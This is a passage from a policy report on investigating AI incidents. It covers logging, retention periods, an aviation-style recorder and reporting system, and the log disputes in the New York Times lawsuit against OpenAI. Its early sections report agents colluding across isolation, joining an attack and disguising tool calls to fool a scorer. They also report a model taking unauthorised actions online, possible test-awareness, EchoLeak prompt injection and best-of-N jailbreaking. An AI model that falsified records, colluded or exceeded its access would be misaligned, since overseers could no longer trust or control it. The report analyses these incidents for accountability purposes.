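The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident with Mythos 5 during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the model took unauthorised actions there. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested.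 Logs from ordinary use could help settle this, since a model has less reason to suspect a test there.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. Of the other companies' incidents, outsiders have examined OpenAI's most closely.

### When agents alter their own transcripts

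Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

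An investigator who read one transcript at a time could easily have missed the scale of this. The team had to combine the transcripts with the agents' messages and reconstruct the timestamps, which may contain small errors. A standard log with reliable times and an identifier for each agent would have made this easier.

In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, the agents had disguised some tool calls so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. A hash chain would not have exposed these false entries. All the cases the team saw were small. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

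The agents showed little tendency to alter their reasoning traces, and often wrote openly in them about tampering with the record. The traces therefore helped expose false tool calls, whereas in the Mythos 5 run, tool results exposed misleading reasoning. Investigators need both the reasoning traces and the record of tool calls and results, and preferably a separate record made by the tools themselves.

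The team could not run the internal model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The team also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although a version of GPT-5.6 had taken part in the attack. In one case, the analysing model did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, so its summary was badly misleading. Investigators therefore have good reason to use a scanner from a different developer, or at least to have people read the most important transcripts in full.

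### EchoLeak and the flattering update

Ezell and colleagues had only public descriptions of EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and could not tell whether the instructions hidden in an email had fooled the model or the model had knowingly followed them. Anthropic's experiments suggest how someone with the logs could have narrowed this down. An investigator could show the email to a fresh copy of the model and ask who wrote the instructions in it. If the copy usually recognised them as a stranger's, the investigator could put the email back into the original prompt, label it more clearly as outside text, and check whether the model still obeyed. Both tests require the email as the harness presented it and the model version in use at the time. Microsoft could fix the flaw without publishing any of this, but other companies had to guess whether the same fix would work for them.

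OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people more often. This case differs from the others because no single transcript shows that anything went wrong. When a chatbot praises someone's business plan, it may be flattering them, or the plan may be good.

The version history and users' complaints linked the change to the update. OpenAI's earlier checks had not prevented the release. The company said in May 2025 that the small number of users who tried the new version beforehand seemed to like it, and that it had no specific test for flattery. User ratings are a weak substitute for such a test, since people often enjoy being flattered.

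An auditor with a random sample and a reliable version field could have measured the change. For example, if the share of flattering replies rose from 10% to 15%, about 700 conversations from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor wouldn't need to know who the users were. But people would first have to agree on a definition of flattery, and the scanner would have to make the same errors on both versions.

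Usage logs couldn't show which of the several changes in the update caused the flattery. To find out, OpenAI would have to build versions with and without each change and compare them. Logs of single conversations also couldn't show whether the flattery led anyone to a bad decision. Finding that out would require following the same users over time.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Records the investigators had | What they established | What remained open |
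|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in real systems | Full transcripts and working models | What the models did, and which evidence or instructions changed it | What the models recognised internally, and the cause in training |
| OpenAI's agents | Over 1,000 transcripts and the agents' messages, but not the main model | The scale of the cooperation, and that agents had falsified records | How typical the behaviour was |
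| EchoLeak | Public descriptions | Which defences had failed | Whether the model was fooled or complied knowingly |
| Flattering update | Version history, test results and users' reactions | Which update caused the change | Which part of the update was responsible |

Tool calls with their results were the most useful records for investigating the intrusions, followed by the full inputs, which made the replays possible. The model version mattered in every case. Reasoning traces gave investigators leads that no other record could, but Anthropic also drew a conclusion from them that it had to withdraw.

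In Anthropic's tests, the most important missing record was an accurate statement of what the model could reach and what it was allowed to access. The prompts stated there was no internet access and didn't list the systems in scope. If the harness had recorded the actual network permissions at the start of each run, a simple program could have compared them with the prompt and raised an alarm before the model acted.

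Most of these accounts come from the companies under investigation. To its credit, Anthropic revised its first conclusion to one less flattering to itself and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. It also agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let staff share confidential information. The OpenAI investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

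METR wants more than this for future investigations, including running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts or environments, interviewing staff and scanning the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. The draft SAFE exchange, a response to this summer's incidents, would add review by other companies. For now, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's choice of what to search and Claude's reading of the results to judge whether those 481 million transcripts contain a fifth intrusion.

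## Flight recorders and confidential incident reporting

Aviation rules set what an aircraft must record, and a public body examines the recordings, so an airline can't choose what accident investigators see. People can also report mistakes through a separate confidential channel. In *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation*, Murdick and Vogel (2025) want a similar system for AI, with a "flight data recorder" for AI systems, mandatory reports of high-risk incidents, and confidential voluntary reports without punishment. At the time, Murdick headed a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and Vogel headed the nonprofit EqualAI.

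### What an aircraft records

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls. US rules list 88 parameters for airliners built after August 2002 and set a range, accuracy and sampling rate for each. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound, including the pilots' conversation, radio calls, warnings and engine noise.

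Once the voice recorder's memory is full, it records over the oldest sound. The earliest models kept 30 minutes, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Later models kept two hours. A bad crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the recording of the end of the flight. After a safe landing, the recorder keeps running for as long as the aircraft has power, so someone has to disconnect it to save the recording.

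The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and this separation leaves the board free to criticise the FAA.

### The lost recording of Alaska Airlines 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,830 feet, soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) covers the accident and what happened to the recordings.

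The panel separated at 17:12. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio, so someone had to disconnect it by about 19:12 to save the sound of the separation. The airline's manual told crews to pull the circuit breaker as soon as possible once the aircraft was secure, but nobody did. By the time maintenance staff got to it, the recorder had recorded over the entire flight. The surviving audio starts at 18:31, more than an hour after the landing.

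The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to talk over the interphone and failed. Without the audio, the NTSB couldn't tell whether anything besides the noise had caused the failures, so it couldn't tell whether the remedy was better equipment, different procedures or more training.

The other records survived. The flight data recorder held about 68 hours of data, and a quick access recorder held about 32 hours. No rule requires a quick access recorder, which airlines use for routine safety monitoring, but this one had more measurements of cabin pressure than the mandatory recorder. It also covered the eight previous flights, and Boeing engineers used its acceleration readings to study how the panel could have stayed in place on those flights while creeping upwards. So even in aviation, the required data did not include everything investigators wanted.

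The missing audio would not have changed the findings about the accident's cause, which went back to a missing record at Boeing's factory. Workers there had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after the panel was closed. Nobody created one, and the aircraft left the factory without the panel's four securing bolts. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor.

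Audio matters more in near misses, where there is no wreckage to examine and the aircraft often flies on. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since 2018 that were hampered because a recorder had overwritten the audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which something is on a runway when it shouldn't be. In 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco instead of the runway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. The recorder had overwritten the audio by the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was.

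### From two hours to 25

The NTSB asked for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in October 2018. Congress required them in 2024, and the FAA issued its rule in February 2026. The rule covers airliners built since 16 May 2025, with later dates for smaller aircraft. Existing airliners must have 25-hour recorders by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators from August 2026.

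In a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000 for the unit alone, or roughly $582 million across the 23,273 aircraft the FAA counted. The NTSB and a recorder manufacturer thought this count was too high. Adding logs to existing software is also likely to cost more than including them from the start, although the work is different from replacing a recorder.

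Of the 114 comments the FAA received on its proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. Some pilots and unions feared that employers would misinterpret conversations. Crews might then censor themselves, and it is dangerous for a pilot to hesitate to speak up. Others objected that a full day of audio would expose crews to scrutiny over earlier flights unrelated to the incident.

The FAA replied that its regulations bar it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or to act against a pilot's licence. Under US law, the NTSB can publish the relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio, and nobody can use its conclusions about an accident's cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

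These limits have gaps. The FAA acknowledges that it has no authority over what an airline does with a recording after getting it back. A pilots' union complained that some countries use recordings in criminal cases, contrary to international standards. Similar limits on the use of AI logs would need to bind the employer as well as the regulator, because the employer usually has the log first.

### Recorders for cars and robots

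Many cars have an event data recorder that keeps data only after a trigger, which US rules define as an airbag deployment or a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The recorder then saves the previous five seconds of data, including speed, braking and accelerator position, with two readings per second. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings per second for future cars, because five seconds of data often didn't show how a crash began.

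A trigger protects privacy well because the recorder saves nothing from an uneventful drive, but it can miss serious harm. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact itself slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h, far below the trigger's threshold.

In 2017, the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, which would continuously record what a robot sensed and its relevant internal states. They wanted investigators to be able to find out both how and why a robot had caused an accident. They and their colleagues later planned mock accidents with real robots, in which volunteers would play the witnesses and investigators. In 2022 they published a draft open standard for social robots, such as those that assist people at home. The draft covers sensor readings, movements and control decisions. Such fields are easier to define for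 a robot's movements than for a chatbot's advice.

### NASA's confidential reports

A recorder can't capture a misunderstanding that a pilot never voices, and nobody listens to the recordings of most flights. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects some of what the recorders miss by letting pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff report anything they think made a flight less safe. The FAA explains that it funds the system but NASA runs it. NASA can't fine a pilot or take away a licence, so people have less reason to fear telling it about a mistake.

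Two analysts look at each report within three days, according to General Aviation News (2019). The pilot training site Boldmethod describes the next steps. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then removes all identifying information, returns the part of the form with the reporter's details as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Most reports then go into a public database. Destroying the original is an important safeguard because courts and employers can't get the reporter's name from NASA afterwards.

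If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others, but only after removing identifying information. According to an FAA circular quoted by the pilots' association AOPA, NASA had run the system for more than 34 years without a breach of confidentiality.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, the agency can't use the report itself against anyone, but it can still act on a violation that it learns about elsewhere. In that case, the reporter can avoid the penalty by meeting certain conditions. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have filed the report within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of these on to the responsible agency with the reporter's name attached.

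NASA received 94,302 reports in 2017, or about 377 per working day. These figures don't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary. For example, General Aviation News notes that the share of reports from outside the airlines had been rising since 2010. Private pilots might have been making more mistakes, or more of them might just have heard about the immunity.

### SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI incidents

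The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a response to this summer's intrusions by AI agents, is modelled on NASA's system. Members would report any case where an AI system enters or exploits another party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses.

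Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so members would have to report an intrusion even if the AI system believed it was in a simulation. The email assistant's leak would probably also be reportable as a breach of confidential information, even though the assistant was only following instructions.

Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would also send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on their remedies within 90 days. If the employer discovered the leaked contract on Monday 9 March 2026 and all the deadlines ran from then, its report to SAFE would be due by Friday 13 March, any preliminary report by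 8 April and the update by 7 June.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents, and it would recommend remedies. According to the Linux Foundation, it might also publish reusable tests and detection rules. For example, if several companies reported hidden text in emails, SAFE could publish a set of such emails so that others could test their filters.

| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
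|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals who work in aviation | Mainly organisations, but also independent researchers |
| Who receives the reports | A government agency that can't punish the reporter | An industry exchange with independent governance |
| What they report | Mistakes and hazards, but not accidents or crimes | Intrusions, breaches and some near misses |
| Time limit | Ten days, to qualify for immunity | Four business days |
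| What becomes public | Reports without identities | The member's own preliminary report, where appropriate |
| Legal protection | Limited immunity from FAA penalties | No formal safe harbour |

SAFE and NASA's system are less alike than SAFE's supporters suggest. NASA's system excludes flight accidents, although the Linux Foundation describes it as a system for analysing and responding to them. Its analysts work mainly from people's own accounts, and recordings from accidents go to the NTSB. Justin Boitano of Nvidia nonetheless told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, where he said investigators can use data from flight recorders. SAFE would combine the NTSB's subject matter with NASA's confidentiality, but without the NTSB's legal powers or the FAA's ability to waive a penalty.

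The lack of a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that disclose an incident, may be the biggest obstacle. A company that reports within four business days puts its failure in writing before it fully understands what happened, and a customer's lawyers might later demand the report. SAFE's supporters are counting on companies to share incidents as they already share warnings about cyberattacks. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. However, a report to SAFE would often describe what the company's own product did, rather than an attacker's wrongdoing.

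NASA's system also lets a mechanic report a problem without asking the airline. Under SAFE, an organisation would usually decide whether to report. If an engineer saw an agent probe a real network but managers considered the incident harmless, the engineer might have no way to report it. Adding a channel for individuals would be useful and would bring the draft closer to NASA's system.

The alliance behind SAFE started on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Intel, Visa and BlackRock were members, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. The incidents that prompted the draft came from some of the companies whose reports would be most useful to SAFE. Government agencies could take part only as observers, with no control.

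In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and no one appears to have announced its adoption since.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests a national hub for AI incidents, with reporting forms that would accept as much information as possible but require very little. This would probably bring in more reports, but many of them would lack the details needed to explain an incident.

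The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make incident reports from different countries comparable. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the system involved. The framework sets no deadlines and does not require anyone to preserve evidence. A report on the email case could establish that an assistant had sent a confidential contract to a stranger, and a researcher could count it alongside similar cases. Security teams would need further details, such as the type of vulnerability, and might want to keep these secret until the company had fixed the problem.

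### Does the comparison with aviation hold?

A fixed list of parameters suits aircraft because altitude means the same thing on every airliner, and the laws of physics connect the readings to what the aircraft did. Much of what matters in an AI incident is text, and people drawing up a list of fields in advance would not have thought to include one for instructions written in white letters on a white background.

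The voice recorder is a closer match, since it also stores whatever people say. Aviation has long kept shorter recordings of sound than of measurements and given them stricter legal protection. AI companies could similarly keep a fixed set of metadata for longer than the content and restrict access to the content. Unlike aviation investigators, who cannot put the same crew back into the same emergency, AI investigators can give the recorded inputs to the same model again, as Anthropic did after its incidents.

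Boitano compares the flight recorder to the harness, which has access to everything the agent does. The comparison is flawed because a flight recorder doesn't help fly the aircraft, while a harness helps run the agent and, as Dai and colleagues showed, can falsify its own log. Their separate monitoring program is closer to a flight recorder. Recording agents' actions on a large scale seems feasible, since Uber already runs a system that reconstructs what its agents did across more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to SiliconANGLE.

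Privacy is harder to protect in AI usage logs than in a cockpit. Pilots know that the recorder is on, they are at work, and their unions can negotiate how others use the recordings. Chatbots have millions of users, many of whom discuss their health or their marriages. Defenders of the comparison can answer that SAFE is mostly about agents at work in organisations, whose staff are more like a flight crew. They can also point to the recording loop, which erases almost everything before anyone hears it. An employee might accept a log of the email assistant on the same terms, but the people who wrote the messages the assistant read would have no say.

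A loop recording is also useful only if someone notices the problem before it is overwritten. Aircraft accidents are usually obvious, yet the near misses on the NTSB's list show that two hours was often too short. Even twenty-five hours would be far too short for many AI incidents. Anthropic found one of its intrusions in August, about seven months after it happened, and the employer in the email case might learn of the leak only when a competitor quotes the contract's prices.

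One answer is to save data when a trigger event occurs, as crash recorders in cars do. The harness could save the full record whenever the assistant sends a file marked confidential to an outside address. This would have recorded the leak with little loss of privacy. But the approach works only for harm that someone has anticipated, and it would have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The largest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. The board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate, and in the Alaska Airlines case it criticised both the manufacturer and the regulator. The outside team that examined OpenAI's agents worked under terms that let OpenAI remove non-public information from its report. Representatives of many kinds of organisation would govern SAFE, to keep any one company from controlling the findings, but SAFE couldn't compel anyone to hand over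 a log.

Defenders can fairly reply that an independent investigator can still work with the company. The NTSB relied on Boeing's engineers to analyse how the panel moved, but kept control of the conclusions. An AI investigator could likewise ask a provider to re-run its model and then decide independently what the results meant. Murdick and Vogel also point out that aviation took half a century to build its present safety system, and they suggest tax incentives and safe harbours to encourage companies to take part in the meantime.

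A confidential channel like NASA's would be quicker to create than an AI version of the NTSB. It needs a recipient that people trust, which could be a university or a public research agency, and a regulator willing to waive some penalties in exchange for information. The regulator is the harder requirement to meet in the United States, where no single agency has the FAA's role for AI, so Congress would probably have to write the immunity into law.

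## How long logs are kept and who may read them

If the employer in the email case discovers the leak after 45 days, the model provider may already have deleted its copy of the interaction. OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete the content of API calls within 30 days, and under some customers' contracts they store none. The employer decides how long to keep its own harness log, subject to any minimum in AI or sector law.

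### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI's *Your data* distinguishes two kinds of stored API data. Abuse monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that label content as harmful or harmless. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, and it can be kept much longer. OpenAI's service for hosting agents keeps its data until the customer deletes it, while audio transcription keeps nothing. Whether the provider still has a record may therefore depend on how the employer built its assistant.

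Anthropic's policies leave it unclear whether the company stores the content of ordinary API calls. *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention*, written for developers, states that the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. An investigator who requests the content of a call ten days after it was made can't tell from these two pages whether a copy will exist.

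For consumers, the main sources are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Deleted within 30 days |
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | The user can delete them at any time |
| Consumer chats after deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
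| De-identified consumer chats | May outlast deletion | Up to 5 years, if the user allows training |
| Flagged content | Longer if "reasonably necessary", with no stated limit | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for flagged content | No separate period | Up to 7 years |

According to an older page, *Data input controls and audit*, Anthropic kept business prompts for 90 days if they might have broken its rules. Today's maximum for flagged content is about eight times as long.

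Businesses also need records for their own compliance staff. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days, so a customer that wants them for longer has to download them regularly. Anthropic keeps the activity feed of its comparable service for six years.

### Stricter rules for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including for customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule also applies when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

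Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that discarded each request immediately after checking it could not link the 300 slightly odd prompts to a single attack.

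Many business customers accepted this reasoning but couldn't accept Anthropic storing their logs. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some operate under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Letting another company hold client data would also mean notifying clients and changing contracts. Anthropic's solution is to let customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Its automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026, and in the meantime has let some eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention.

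OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs have become similar since Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies as opposites. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes "Private Safety Processing", which also looks for patterns across interactions while the customer controls the content or the keys. OpenAI's API policy lets it withdraw zero data retention for particular models from particular customers, with written notice. OpenAI staff may then read content that its classifiers flag if the company considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

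### What zero data retention leaves behind

Customers have to apply for zero data retention. OpenAI must approve each customer, and it makes approved customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. Anthropic enables zero data retention separately for each organisation, and doesn't offer it for consumer plans or the ordinary chat interfaces of business plans. Both companies generally exclude features that must store data, such as hosted agents.

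Zero-retention contracts also have exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review and report them. Both companies also keep data when the law requires it.

If the employer had such a contract and no classifier had flagged the leak, the provider could probably show an investigator which account called which model and how many tokens it used. The provider would not have the stranger's message or the model's reasoning trace. Private Safety Processing might also produce an alert, but OpenAI would see only its category and severity.

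Letting customers hold the logs is tolerable in the email case, because the employer is a victim of the attack and has good reason to open them. It works badly when the customer is the suspect. A company that used a model to run a fraud would hold the evidence against itself, and OpenAI's design would let it choose whether to share content in an investigation. The alert might be enough for OpenAI to close the account, but it wouldn't show what the company had done. A court could order the company to produce its logs if it still had them.

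### How long is long enough?

The answer depends on how long incidents take to come to light. As an illustration, suppose that the delay follows an exponential distribution, which means that an undiscovered incident has the same chance of surfacing on any given day. If the retention period is T days and the average delay is m days, the share of incidents whose record still exists on discovery is:

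share = 1 − e^(−T/m)

| Retention period | Average delay of 60 days | Average delay of 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 22% |
| 90 days | 78% | 53% |
| 180 days | 95% | 78% |
| 360 days | 99.8% | 95% |

With an average delay of 60 days, a company that deletes logs after 30 days loses the records of about six incidents in ten. Keeping logs for 180 days would save most of those records. Extending the period to 360 days would increase the share of incidents with surviving records by less than five percentage points.

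Both averages are assumptions, and the real pattern may be less favourable. Some incidents are found only because someone happens to look, as with the January intrusion that Anthropic found in August. Logs also keep expiring after an incident is found, until someone asks every company involved to stop deleting them.

Storing the logs would cost a large provider relatively little. For example, a provider that handles a billion interactions a day, at 20 kilobytes each, would log 20 terabytes a day, or 3.6 petabytes over 180 days. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing one copy would cost $72,000 a month.

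Agent logs need more space. The 48,560 input tokens in the email case, many of them repeats, come to roughly 194 kilobytes of text. If the provider stored every input whole, a billion such interactions a day would fill about 35 petabytes in 180 days. Storing repeated text only once would save much of that space.

### Keeping content briefly and metadata for longer

Tiered retention gives each part of the record its own period. An employer might choose the following periods for its email assistant:

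| Part of the record | Period |
|---|---|
| Content of ordinary interactions | 30 days |
| Content of interactions that send a file outside the company | 180 days |
| Metadata | 2 years |
| Flagged interactions | On hold until someone reviews them |

The second row follows Ezell and colleagues' advice to keep logs for longer where an incident could be more severe.

Keeping content for 30 days and metadata for two years saves a lot of storage. With the provider's billion interactions a day, 30 days of content takes up 600 terabytes, and two years of metadata adds 730 terabytes if each interaction's metadata takes one kilobyte. Keeping everything for two years would take 14.6 petabytes, about eleven times as much. Deleting content after 30 days also leaves far fewer conversations for a thief to steal.

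When a classifier flags an interaction, the system should suspend deletion automatically, because a person may not review the alert within 30 days. The hold should also cover any other interactions from the same account that have not yet been deleted. If an email on Monday planted an instruction that took effect on Thursday, flagging Thursday's interaction could then preserve the record of the email. The deployer would need to pass the hold on to the model provider and the office suite, whose deletion schedules would otherwise continue.

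If the classifier fails to flag the leak, however, the evidence expires. The second row of the table therefore relies on a simple fact about the interaction instead of a judgement about harm. False alarms are also a problem, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of a billion daily interactions would put ten million harmless ones on hold every day. A deadline for reviewing flags would keep these from piling up for years.

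### The case against keeping logs

Logs that are useful to investigators are also useful to anyone else who obtains them. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a company that keeps these conversations risks having them read by hackers, curious employees, and lawyers in disputes unrelated to the user. Deleting the conversations is the only safeguard that still works if all the others fail. Users who know that their conversations are kept and could be exposed may stop asking for advice, including those who need it most.

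Part of this argument is law in the EU, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR's data minimisation rule limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation rule forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Neither rule sets a number of days, so a company has to justify a retention period for each purpose. Detecting attacks that unfold over a month may justify keeping content for 30 days, but it doesn't justify keeping it for another year in case a researcher wants to study it.

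People can also demand that the company erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The company can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims, or if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. These rules still apply if the company replaces names with codes but can link the codes to people.

The controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, is mainly responsible for justifying how long logs are kept. Anthropic describes itself as a processor for its API, which means it handles the data on the customer's behalf. For the email assistant, the employer would usually be the controller. The employer would also have to deal with requests from the nine people whose messages the assistant read, even though its log is organised by employee.

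The GDPR doesn't rule out long retention. Security is a legitimate purpose, and an employer with evidence that leaks typically surface after two months could make a good case for keeping records of an agent's outgoing actions for 180 days. The same evidence would weaken the case for 360 days, since few of the records kept for the extra half-year would be needed. For a general chatbot that can't take actions, keeping everyone's conversations for even 180 days seems hard to defend.

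### The New York Times and ChatGPT's deleted chats

A lawsuit can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of the newspaper's articles. Other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work for users.

In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting part of this evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang asked about a hypothetical user who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, then heard about the case and asked OpenAI to delete the chats. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

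OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. It also argued that keeping everything was disproportionate and disregarded its users' privacy. Three days later, Wang refused to change the order. Her ruling, *Order* (Wang, 2025), leaves open whether deleted chats differ from those OpenAI keeps.

Which chats survive deletion matters more than how many do. Suppose users delete a fifth of their chats, and newspaper text appears in 5% of the deleted chats but only 1% of the others. The true rate is then 1.8%, but a sample of the surviving chats would give 1%, however large it was.

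According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without zero data retention, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. So ordinary users who pressed "delete" had less protection than large companies. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

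OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October it still had some data from April to September under a legal hold, which only a small legal and security team could access. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

By then the dispute had moved on to who could read the logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) says the parties later argued over a sample of 20 million, at most about 0.1% of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

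OpenAI argued that producing the whole sample would invade the privacy of people unconnected to the case. It offered instead to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang found that OpenAI had not shown how users would be at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order restricting how the parties may use evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026 and rejected the search proposal, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

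A search would have exposed far fewer conversations, as data minimisation calls for. But the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search and couldn't have checked the conversations it missed. An independent expert with access to the full sample might have addressed both concerns.

OpenAI says it complied and provided the data under controls meant to prevent the newspaper from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. It also complains that Wang and the newspaper relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

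In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after the parties agreed on how to de-identify them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Even complete logs from later couldn't show how the system behaved without the filter.

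The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that some deletions continued after the preservation order. They also allege that OpenAI substituted other logs for millions of those they had requested, and redacted the sample of 20 million so heavily that it became "unusable". They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs show substantial copying. OpenAI accuses the newspaper of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues without a trial.

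The preservation order did not cover conversations that OpenAI had never stored. This gives companies that worry about lawsuits a new reason to ask for zero data retention, and providers a new reason to offer it, even though it leaves less evidence for safety investigations as well as for lawsuits.

### Controlling who reads the logs

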